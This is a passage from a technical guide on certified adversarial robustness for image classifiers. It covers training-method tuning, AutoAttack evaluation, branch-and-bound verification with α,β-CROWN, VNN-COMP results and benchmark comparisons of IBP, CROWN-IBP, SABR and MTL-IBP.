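The right τ and α depend strongly on the radius. For 1/255 and 2/255, α is at most 0.002, so the box loss has very little weight. For 8/255, the best certified results have α and τ close to 0.5, which was the highest value the search allowed, so higher values might have done better.

Recent work had dropped the clean loss from IBP and CROWN-IBP, but the κ column shows that every setting in the table keeps some of it until the end of training. At 8/255, the tuned IBP network had almost the same certified accuracy as the one in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 50.98% compared with 48.51%.

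In CROWN-IBP, β sets how much weight training gives to the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds over plain interval bounds. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it is better to keep the tighter bounds throughout training, while at 8/255 training should end with interval bounds alone. This is consistent with the paradox that training with tighter bounds can produce lower certified robustness.

There is less agreement on the schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP did better with four or five clean epochs instead of one, and SABR did better with a ramp of just over 100 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR did better with a ramp of 25 to 44 epochs, and CROWN-IBP did better on both measures with less of Shi and colleagues' regulariser. A published schedule is therefore a reasonable start, but it may not be the best one for new data.

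Few users need a search of this size. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it took 237 hours of computing, with one H100 GPU per run. Kaulen and colleagues also tried 20 values of α while keeping the other settings from the original MTL-IBP paper. At 8/255 this sweep gave results comparable to those of the full search, but at 2/255 the full search was somewhat better.

MTL-IBP with published settings and a few values of α is a sensible first attempt. The useful range of α is about 0.001 to 0.01 for a radius near 2/255, and 0.2 to 0.7 for 8/255. If attacks take too much computation, IBP with κ is the simplest alternative. For either method, the settings are best chosen on held-out training data, because tuning on the test set, which is common in this field, has made certified networks look better than they were.

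### What an existing network can't use directly

Batch normalisation is one of two parts of the recipe that conflict with keeping a trained network as it is. The standard test network, CNN7, has it before every ReLU because it improves IBP training, but an existing network may not have any.

The user can add batch normalisation for training and remove it afterwards. Once its statistics are fixed, a batch normalisation layer only multiplies and shifts its input. If the previous layer computes 3x + 1, and batch normalisation subtracts 2 and then doubles the result, together they compute 6x − 2. One layer with new weights can do the same, so the finished network can return to its original architecture with identical scores and boxes. This works only if the batch normalisation directly follows a dense or convolutional layer. Adding it to a trained network initially leaves the output unchanged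 if its scale and shift are set to the standard deviation and mean it measures.

If the network already has batch normalisation, the training code should set its statistics once per batch, from the clean images, and use them for both the attack and the bounds. Mao and colleagues found implementations that changed the statistics several times before each weight update, and others that computed them from only part of the batch when splitting a large batch to save memory. Researchers disagree on whether to include attacked images in the statistics, and Kaulen and colleagues write that it's unclear whether this makes a decisive difference.

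The other conflict is initialisation, because a pretrained network has to keep its weights and so starts with wide boxes. In the untrained six-layer example described earlier, ε = 0.1 gave the class scores a box radius of about 18,000. Starting with a radius of 1 would require an ε of about 0.000006, and a linear ramp to 0.1 over 80 epochs would reach a radius of about 225 after one epoch. For a pretrained network, it therefore makes sense to increase ε exponentially at first, update it with every batch and keep Shi and colleagues' regulariser.

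How well this works is uncertain, because Kaulen's and Melis's teams both train their certified networks from new weights. In Ayers and colleagues' MNIST experiment with PaRoT, the retrained network had a slightly higher verified error than a similar one trained on boxes from the start. If there is enough compute for two runs, it is worth trying both approaches. The second run can use the special initialisation, with the old network as the teacher.

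### Recognising a failed run

When the boxes explode, the box loss rises far above the clean loss, often by orders of magnitude, and may become invalid. If this happens at the start, the initial ε is too large or the initialisation is unsuitable. If it happens partway through the ramp, the usual remedies are a slower ramp, a lower learning rate or more regularisation. Clipping the gradient, as in the code above, limits the damage from a single bad batch.

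Exploding boxes can also lead to a network that gives the same prediction for every input. Such a network has boxes of zero width, and if it scores all classes equally, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten classes or ln 200 ≈ 5.30 with 200. When the box loss is stuck above that value, the network can lower it by ignoring the image. A box loss that settles almost exactly at that value, with clean accuracy near chance, therefore suggests that the network has collapsed in this way, and counting how often it predicts each class will confirm this. Putting more weight on the clean or attack loss helps, but if most neurons have switched off, it's better to restart from an earlier checkpoint because such neurons rarely recover.

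Mao and colleagues saw TAPS partially collapse on MNIST when they used one attack for all classes and left only one ReLU layer in the attacked part of the network. Clean accuracy was 31.47%, compared with 97.94% when they used a separate attack for each class.

A more gradual drop in clean accuracy is normal, especially at large radii. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's students were 9.5 points less accurate on clean images than their teachers at 2/255, and 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255. If the drop is larger than the application can tolerate, raising κ or lowering τ or α can reduce it, but a smaller certified radius may be the only way to keep enough accuracy. A network that does much better on training data than on held-out data is overfitting, and an ℓ1 penalty on the weights can help.

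Too little weight on the box loss causes the opposite failure, in which the network resists attacks but a verifier can't prove it. The TAPS experiments on MNIST at ε = 0.3 show the progression:

| Weight on TAPS relative to IBP | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Verification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% | 7 s |
| 10 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% | 16 s |
| 20 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% | 74 s |
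| TAPS only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817 s |

The last two rows cover only part of the test set because verification reached a two-day limit. Clean and attack accuracy hardly change, so neither would reveal the problem during training. It's useful to run a verifier on a few dozen held-out images every few epochs. For small radii, this should be a stronger verifier than IBP, because the best networks at those radii have loose boxes, and IBP may fail to prove them robust even when training is going well.

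## Checking that the trained network is robust

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, and bounds can fail to prove inputs that are robust, so a full check uses both. It starts with the quickest methods and gives the slower ones only the inputs that remain open:

1. Fix the test inputs, the perturbation set and the preprocessing.
2. Measure clean accuracy. An input that the network already misclassifies needs no further testing.
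3. Run a strong set of attacks on the correctly classified inputs.
4. Compute cheap bounds for the inputs on which every attack failed.
5. Run complete verification on the inputs that the cheap bounds don't prove.

### Preprocessing and the effective ε

Most image pipelines normalise each colour channel before passing the image to the network. They turn a pixel value p into (p − μ)/σ, where μ is the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation. A change of ε in the pixel then becomes a change of ε/σ in the network's input.

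For the red channel of CIFAR-10, σ is about 0.247, so a radius of 8/255 (0.0314) becomes 0.127 after normalisation. If someone applies 8/255 to the normalised values instead, the pixels can change by only 0.0314 × 0.247 = 0.0077, or about 2/255. The check then covers a quarter of the stated radius, and the network looks much more robust than it is. Each channel has its own σ, so no single corrected ε is exactly right for all three.

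It is easier to put the normalisation inside the model that the tools test:

```python
class WithNormalisation(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model, mean, std):
        super().__init__()
        self.model = model
        self.register_buffer("mean", torch.tensor(mean).view(1, -1, 1, 1))
        self.register_buffer("std", torch.tensor(std).view(1, -1, 1, 1))

    def forward(self, x):
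        return self.model((x - self.mean) / self.std)

tested = WithNormalisation(model, mean, std).eval()
```

The original model stays unchanged, and ε is in pixel units for every attack and bound. The call to `eval()` switches off dropout and makes batch normalisation use its stored statistics, as in deployment.

Other preprocessing steps can also change ε. If the attacker can alter a photo before the software resizes it, the perturbation set should be defined on the original photo. A bilinear resize takes weighted averages, so a change of at most ε stays at most ε. A bicubic resize uses some negative weights. Halfway between pixels, a common version has the weights −0.094, 0.594, 0.594 and −0.094 along each axis. Their absolute values add up to 1.375, so in two dimensions a change of ε can grow to 1.375²ε ≈ 1.89ε. A check that perturbs the resized image by at most ε would miss these larger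 changes.

Verifiers often read a model from an ONNX file instead of from the original code, so the exported version needs the same score comparison as a wrapped model.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to replace hand-tuned attacks with a fixed suite. Its standard version runs four attacks in sequence, and each works only on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

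- **APGD on cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD** pushes the image towards one particular wrong class at a time, for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. It uses a different loss, described below.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class. It treats the class boundary as flat near the current point, jumps to it, and pulls the result back towards the original image. The attack succeeds if the change is within ε.
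- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a random square patch of the image, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries up to 5,000 times.

The targeted loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

where z_y is the correct class's score, z_t is the target's, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property. The formula needs at least four classes, so a network with fewer classes needs a custom selection of attacks.

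With the model above, the code is short:

```python
from autoattack import AutoAttack

attack = AutoAttack(tested, norm="Linf", eps=8/255, version="standard")
x_adv = attack.run_standard_evaluation(x_test, y_test, bs=250)
```

AutoAttack works with pixel values from 0 to 1 and clips to that range, which is another reason to keep the normalisation inside the model. It is also designed for networks that always give the same output for the same input. A network with random layers needs the `rand` version, which averages gradients over several runs.

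Mao and colleagues tested their attack-trained networks with AutoAttack. For networks trained on bounds, they combined PGD with the counterexample search of MN-BaB, a complete verifier, and found this combination slightly stronger than AutoAttack on those networks.

### How an attack can miss a weakness

The toy network shows how a gradient can disappear without the network becoming more robust. With ε = 0.2, x₂ can fall to 0.2, where the margin is −0.1, so adversarial examples exist. Multiplying both class scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but raises the margin at the original input, (0.5, 0.4), from 0.3 to 300. The wrong class's probability there is then e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy is therefore exactly zero, and PGD starting from that input never moves.

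Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, failed in a similar way. It trains a second copy of a network on the first copy's probabilities. During training, it divides the scores used to compute the probabilities by a large constant, called the temperature. The deployed network leaves out this division, so its scores are very large and its gradients often vanish. The method worked with any architecture and seemed to cut the success rate of the attacks of the time from 95% to 0.5%. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores directly and succeeded 100% of the time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

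Rounding the input has the same effect on gradients, since tiny changes to the input don't change the rounded value. The usual remedy is to keep the rounding when computing the output but treat it as a smooth function when computing the gradient.

An attack may also stop too early. On the toy network with ε = 0.2, PGD starts from the original input and takes steps of 0.02. After seven steps, x₂ is 0.26 and the margin is still positive, at 0.02. The eighth step takes x₂ to 0.24, where the network is wrong. From a random starting point, the attack may have to cross the whole perturbation set, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. For a radius of 8/255, this means at least 16 steps of 1/255, so five are too few.

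The gradient attacks probably aren't working properly if Square Attack breaks many images that they missed, or if a single-step attack does better than PGD. Accuracy should also fall to chance when ε is very large. At ε = 0.5, an attack can turn every image into the same plain grey, and the network can give that grey only one label. If the network still seems to classify most images correctly, the attack isn't working.

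### Cheap bounds first

In their comparison of certified training methods, Kaulen and colleagues run IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN in order of increasing computation, using each later method only on inputs that the earlier ones fail to prove. The same order works for the final check of a network. An input counts as proved when one method gives a positive lower bound for every margin. The matrix `C` in the earlier auto_LiRPA code has a row of zeros for the correct class, and the test has to skip that row or no input will pass.

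Because of rounding, it's safer to require a lower limit slightly above zero, such as 0.0001 for scores of ordinary size. Inputs that still have no proof then go to a complete verifier.

### Splitting an undecided ReLU

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, bound each one, and keep splitting the cases whose bounds are too loose.

At ε = 0.1, CROWN already proves the toy network robust, so take ε = 0.125. Now x₁ ranges from 0.375 to 0.625 and x₂ from 0.275 to 0.525. The input to the second ReLU, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, ranges from −0.15 to 0.35, so this ReLU may be on or off. CROWN replaces it with the chord h₂ ≤ 0.7z₂ + 0.105, which gives

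$$m \ge 0.3x_1 + 1.7x_2 - 0.605 \ge -0.025$$

The lower limit is negative and the input is undecided, although the true minimum is 0.05. Branch and bound splits the ReLU into its two cases:

- **On** (x₁ ≥ x₂). Here h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂, so m = 2x₂ − 0.5. With x₂ at least 0.275, the margin is at least 0.05.
- **Off** (x₁ ≤ x₂). Here h₂ is zero, so m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. At the lower limits of both inputs, this is 0.375 + 0.275 − 0.5 = 0.15.

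Every input in the perturbation set belongs to one of these two cases, so the margin is at least 0.05. The chord caused all of the error, and neither case needs it.

The bound for the off case is still looser than it could be. The point (0.375, 0.275) has x₁ above x₂, so it doesn't belong to that case at all. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, uses the condition x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 to tighten the bound. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) to the margin, with β at least zero (and unrelated to the β in CROWN-IBP), can only lower it in this case:

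$$m \ge x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 + \beta(x_1 - x_2)$$

With β = 1, the right side is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.25, and 0.25 is the true minimum for the off case. In a real network, the verifier finds good values of β by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for slopes.

A larger network has many ReLUs that could be on or off. After each split, the verifier drops the cases it has proved and splits another ReLU in the rest. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and reports a counterexample. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve the case exactly, so the search eventually ends. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so verifiers need a time limit.

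### α,β-CROWN and the verification competition

α,β-CROWN combines these searches with the bounds of auto_LiRPA and processes many cases at once on a GPU. It is therefore a natural choice for a PyTorch model that auto_LiRPA already supports. It can also split nonlinear operations other than ReLU. Some problems need a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. MATLAB users have had an interface since release R2026a, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

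The main public test of such tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every year from 2021 to 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules and results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers ran each tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

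These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

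Katz and colleagues verified the ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, though some of those early runs took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem under a limit of 116 seconds per problem, where solving means finding either a proof or a counterexample.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them, and even a huge network can be easy to verify when few pixels change. The transformers are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved at a radius of only 1/255. These shares aren't certified accuracies, because the transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images that simple CROWN bounds could verify. The ResNets were also trained in a way that made them easier to bound, so an ordinary network of the same size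 would probably be much harder to verify.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN earned full marks on at least six benchmarks in the extended track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Other tools matched it or came close on some of these benchmarks. On one for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN solved 50 problems, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved 49.

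Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2025, one benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof had to be false. CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12, while α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. NNV had left only 10 problems unproved, so at least 19 of its reported proofs were wrong. NNV's developers note that one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

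A user can run a similar test by giving the verifier inputs on which an attack has already succeeded. If the verifier certifies even one of them as robust, either it has a bug or the attack and the verifier use different preprocessing.

### Reporting the result for 1,000 test images

Suppose a network classifies 820 of 1,000 test images correctly. AutoAttack causes misclassifications on 130 of them, which leaves 690. Quickly computed bounds prove 560 of these robust, and the remaining 130 go to complete verification. The verifier proves 75 robust, finds counterexamples for 15 and runs out of time on 40.

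| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 180 |
| Attacked successfully (130 + 15) | 145 |
| Proved (560 + 75) | 635 |
| Undecided | 40 |

Clean accuracy is 82.0%. The attack accuracy against AutoAttack alone is 69.0%, but the verifier's counterexamples lower it to 67.5%. Certified accuracy is 63.5%. If all 40 undecided images are vulnerable, the network is robust on 635 images, and if none are, it is robust on 675. So

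$$63.5\% \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy on these images} \;\le\; 67.5\%$$

A report should give all four counts, along with ε, the attack and the verifier's time limit. Undecided images count as failures in certified accuracy, but it is wrong to say that the network fails on 36.5% of the images.

Attack accuracy and certified accuracy can differ greatly for a network without certified training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network had an attack accuracy of 72.41%. They list its certified accuracy as about 0% because the verifier hadn't proved any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The network's true robustness could therefore be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. For their MTL-IBP network, the range was only 64.41% to 67.69%. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but we can't tell from these results.

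Ten images are also very few. A verifier that could prove robustness for 26% of all images would have about a 5% chance of proving it for none in a random sample of ten. In the example with 1,000 images, random sampling adds about three percentage points of uncertainty to each end of the range, so true robust accuracy on new images of the same kind probably lies between 60.5% and 70.4%. With 100 images, it would add about nine points to each end.

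The images used to check robustness should be a random sample, because the first few hundred in a sorted dataset may all belong to one class. They should be chosen before anyone sees the results and should not be used for tuning.

### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate applies to one input and one perturbation set. A network certified on an image at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 might still misclassify that image at 9/255 or after a small rotation.

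Guarantees for other kinds of change need their own perturbation sets, which can be very narrow. One benchmark in the 2025 competition covers camera movement in indoor scenes, with example radii of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees. Even at such small radii, the best tools failed to solve or wrongly answered one or two of the 100 problems.

The certificate also depends on the arithmetic, because most verifiers don't fully account for floating-point rounding. PyRAT's developers say theirs does. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because the hardware rounded differently, so the organisers scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. Converting a network to 8-bit integers after the check changes its function much more than these rounding differences do, so the converted network needs its own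 check.

Certified accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee that the network will be correct or robust on any particular new input. The software can compute bounds for a new input, but without the correct label it can prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, not that the prediction is correct.

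## Results against earlier robust-training methods

Comparing an automatic tool with hand-written code is different from comparing training methods. The tool only sets up the calculation of the bounds, while the loss, the radius and the schedule determine what the network learns from them. Two programs that apply the same rules to the same network should produce the same bounds apart from rounding, so any drop in performance would have to come from different rules, different settings or a bug.

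### PaRoT, DiffAI and MixTrain

Ayers and colleagues tested PaRoT on the six architectures that DiffAI's developers had used: a fully connected network (FFNN), four plain convolutional networks and Skip, whose convolutional branches merge. They trained each one for 100 epochs, with a weight of 0.1 on the robust part of the loss. The radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.007 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training had left all the verified errors at 100%, and training on bounds changed them to these:

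| Network | MNIST, box | MNIST, hybrid zonotope | CIFAR-10, box | CIFAR-10, hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFNN | 30.6% | 30.2% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| ConvSmall | 12.8% | 91.8% | 72.0% | 96.2% |
| ConvMed | 13.6% | 88.6% | 69.6% | 96.4% |
| ConvBig | 14.0% | 74.2% | 71.2% | 99.4% |
| ConvSuper | 12.2% | 72.4% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Skip | 11.0% | 10.0% | 73.2% | 74.0% |

On MNIST, box training worked well on all five convolutional networks and raised clean error by at most 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it had no effect on ConvSuper's verified error. ConvSuper's clean error was 33.6%, compared with 34.4% from ordinary training, which suggests that the robust part of the loss barely influenced the weights. Ayers and colleagues give one fixed ε per dataset and don't mention increasing it gradually during training, so the boxes may have been too wide from the start to guide training.

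The hybrid zonotope results are odder. The four plain convolutional networks did badly even though the verifier used the same kind of bound as their training, while FFNN and Skip did about as well as with boxes. The same split appears on both datasets, so unlucky starting weights are probably not the cause. Convolutions alone don't explain it either, because Skip has them too. Ayers and colleagues leave the cause to future work. The split may be an early case of tighter bounds giving a worse training signal.

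They conclude that their results are similar to DiffAI's and in many cases better, and they attribute the exceptions to implementation differences and random starting weights. But they don't print DiffAI's figures beside their own or say how large the exceptions are. Every MNIST figure in their comparison is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests they used 500 test images. With a verified error near 12%, a sample that small has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the experiment could have revealed a large loss from automatic conversion but not a loss of a point or two.

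The attack results don't help with this comparison. In Ayers and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PGD raised the error by at most 0.8 points, even on ordinarily trained networks. At the slightly larger radius of 2/255, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' network by 16 points, even though that network was trained with PGD to resist attacks. Ayers and colleagues' attack was therefore probably much too weak, or used the wrong scale.

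A better test, without any training, would be to copy one set of weights into both tools and compare the bounds on the same images. Ayers and colleagues refined several of DiffAI's activation rules, so bounds that use those rules may differ, but the box bounds of a ReLU network should match to within rounding. They report total training times similar to DiffAI's on the same model of graphics card.

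Ayers and colleagues also concede that MixTrain, another method for training on bounds, did better than both PaRoT and DiffAI. MixTrain changes the balance between the clean and robust losses from epoch to epoch and computes bounds for only a random sample of the training examples. PaRoT's users write their own loss, so they can copy the changing balance, and Ayers and colleagues planned to look into the sampling. MixTrain's better results are therefore evidence about training methods and don't count against automatic conversion.

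### What auto_LiRPA achieved in 2020

PyTorch allows a slightly better comparison with hand-written code. Xu and colleagues quote an error of 54.02% on clean CIFAR-10 images and a verified error of 66.94% at 8/255 for the original CROWN-IBP, whose developers wrote the bounds for simple feedforward networks. The same general approach with auto_LiRPA gave 53.71% and 66.62%. The networks differed, and Xu and colleagues added loss fusion, so the improvement of about 0.3 points in each proves little, but there is no sign that automatic conversion made the results worse.

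The main experiment compared IBP with the tighter IBP+Backward bounds on four architectures. The errors below are for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

| Data | Network | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, IBP+Backward | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, IBP+Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 57.95% | 53.71% | 69.56% | 66.62% |
| | DenseNet | 57.21% | 56.03% | 69.59% | 67.57% |
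| | WideResNet | 58.07% | 53.89% | 70.04% | 67.77% |
| | ResNeXt | 56.32% | 53.85% | 70.41% | 68.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CNN-7 | 78.54% | 78.42% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| | DenseNet | 78.40% | 77.96% | 86.87% | 85.44% |
| | WideResNet | 73.54% | 72.18% | 85.15% | 84.14% |
| | ResNeXt | 78.94% | 78.58% | 87.70% | 86.95% |

The tighter bounds lowered both errors in all eight cases. Verified error fell by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. The more elaborate architectures brought no benefit on CIFAR-10, where the plain CNN-7 had the lowest verified error. Still, certified training ran on DenseNet and ResNeXt and came within two points of CNN-7, which is useful for someone who already has one of those networks.

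Xu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. At 1/255, its clean error was 83.77%, its PGD error 89.74% and its verified error 91.27%. This improved on the best earlier result, from IBP, which had a clean error of 84.04% and a verified error of 93.87%. However, the network still classified only about one image in six correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for fewer than one in eleven.

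These results are now mainly of historical interest, because in Mao and colleagues' 2025 benchmark plain IBP reached a verified error of 64.72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lower than any figure in the table. Better initialisation, regularisation and tuning, together with a stronger verifier, reduced IBP's verified error by almost five points from Xu and colleagues' 69.56%, compared with a three-point reduction from switching to tighter bounds in 2020.

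### Why results from different set-ups can't be ranked

Ranking the methods by the figures so far would be misleading because they were measured at different radii. On CIFAR-10, PaRoT's ConvMed has a verified error of 69.6% at a radius of 0.007, or 1.8/255, while auto_LiRPA's CNN-7 has 66.62% at 8/255. A network proved robust at 8/255 is also robust at every smaller radius, so CNN-7's error at 1.8/255 can't be above 66.62% and is probably much lower.

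Architecture can affect verified error more than the training method does. On Tiny ImageNet, training with tighter bounds gave a lower verified error than plain IBP on each network. But the WideResNet trained with plain IBP had a lower verified error (85.15%) than the CNN-7 trained with tighter bounds (87.31%), so comparing only those two results would make IBP look like the better method.

The choice of verifier can even reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with two quick methods and with MN-BaB, a complete verifier. These are the certified accuracies:

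| Training method | Checked with IBP | Checked with CROWN-IBP | Checked with MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The MTL-IBP network looks useless when evaluated with IBP but is the best of the four when evaluated with MN-BaB. The number of unstable ReLUs, those that switch on or off somewhere in the perturbation set, helps to explain this difference. In the IBP-trained network, random sampling found that at least 0.97% of ReLUs were unstable, and IBP's bounds allowed at most 1.26%. In the MTL-IBP network, the two figures were 1.53% and 3.42%. IBP's bounds therefore describe the first network almost exactly but greatly overstate how much the second can change.

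Two strong verifiers differ far less when both have enough time. The complete verifiers MN-BaB and Oval disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255. It is therefore reasonably safe to compare recent papers that used different complete verifiers with similar time limits, but not to compare them with a 2020 paper that used quick bounds.

### Retuning the older methods

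Papers on certified training usually copy their rivals' results from earlier publications because rerunning every method takes too much computation. This favors the newest method, which has been carefully tuned and often evaluated with a better verifier. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove this advantage. They implemented six certified methods and two attack-based ones in the same code, tuned each method, and used it to train a CNN7 network. They evaluated the certified methods with the same verification procedure, limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

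Almost every certified method improved on its published certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, had the largest gain in three of the five settings and tied with IBP for the largest in a fourth. The table shows how far the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) led IBP in certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Lead in published results | Lead in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
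| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 points | 0.26 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

At the large radii, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, retuning removed about 70% of the newer methods' small lead over IBP. The remaining lead is within the variation between training runs. Over three random seeds at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% and SABR 34.97%, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.62 points. The newer methods still have higher clean accuracy at 8/255, with 54.28% for MTL-IBP and 48.51% for IBP. At the small radii on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, the newer methods are clearly better on both measures.

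It is hard to say how much of IBP's improvement came from tuning and how much from corrected code. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's published settings gave 93.10% in the original code and 93.18% in CTBench, and tuning then raised this to 93.80%, which suggests that most of the gain came from tuning. But when Mao and colleagues used the same settings in both CTBench and an earlier codebase to train a smaller network, CNN5, IBP's certified accuracy was 92.88% in CTBench and 81.81% in the earlier codebase. They had tuned those settings in CTBench, which probably exaggerates the difference.

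Different methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none of the six certified networks could be proved robust on 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, while all six could on 2,268. If their results were independent, the expected numbers would be 766 and 18. Some images seem to be hard for every current method, so switching methods is unlikely to help with most of them.

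CTBench also tests networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training usually did better than ordinary training, especially on blur and noise, but it failed on changes in brightness. PaRoT's brightness set is a better choice for those. Higher certified accuracy didn't reliably mean better results on corrupted images.

Mao and colleagues compare their bound-based results with published figures for an adaptive form of randomized smoothing designed for ℓ∞ changes. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while plain IBP reached 55.99% and 35.28%. The experiments used different networks, but the gap at 8/255 is probably too wide for that to explain it.

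### Searching the whole trade-off

CTBench chose settings mainly for certified accuracy, and a single result per method doesn't show how much clean accuracy was lost by doing so. In 2020, for example, Xu and colleagues quoted a method by Balunović and Vechev with a clean error of 48.3% and a verified error of 72.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its clean error was 5.4 points lower than that of auto_LiRPA's CNN-7, but its verified error was 5.9 points higher, so which network is better depends on what the user needs.

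Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network does at least as well on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one of them. They looked for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on CNN7 as follows:

1. Run an automated search three times with different random seeds, training 100 networks each time. This gives 300 networks per method and benchmark.
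2. Score each network on clean accuracy and on certified accuracy from quick bounds. Ignore regions of little practical interest, such as networks below 60% clean or 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.
3. Merge the three fronts and keep one network from each group of near-duplicates.
4. Check the remaining networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search measures a front by the area it covers. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding a network with 70% clean and 64% certified accuracy increases the area by 0.7 × (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.028. After ten random trials, a statistical model predicts both accuracies for untried settings, and the search picks the settings with the largest expected gain in area.

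On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP reach the combined front. SABR is the better choice for clean accuracy. One of its networks has higher clean and certified accuracy (81.96% and 64.11%) than MTL-IBP (81.54% and 62.82%). MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, but SABR's best is only 0.12 points lower. The two methods' strengths differ more clearly on Tiny ImageNet, where SABR reaches 42.27% clean accuracy and MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy.

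At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. IBP, the oldest method, leads at the high end of clean accuracy. Its most accurate network reaches 62.20% on clean images, three points more than the closest SABR network, and its certified accuracy is only 0.35 points lower. SABR and MTL-IBP do better where certified accuracy is higher.

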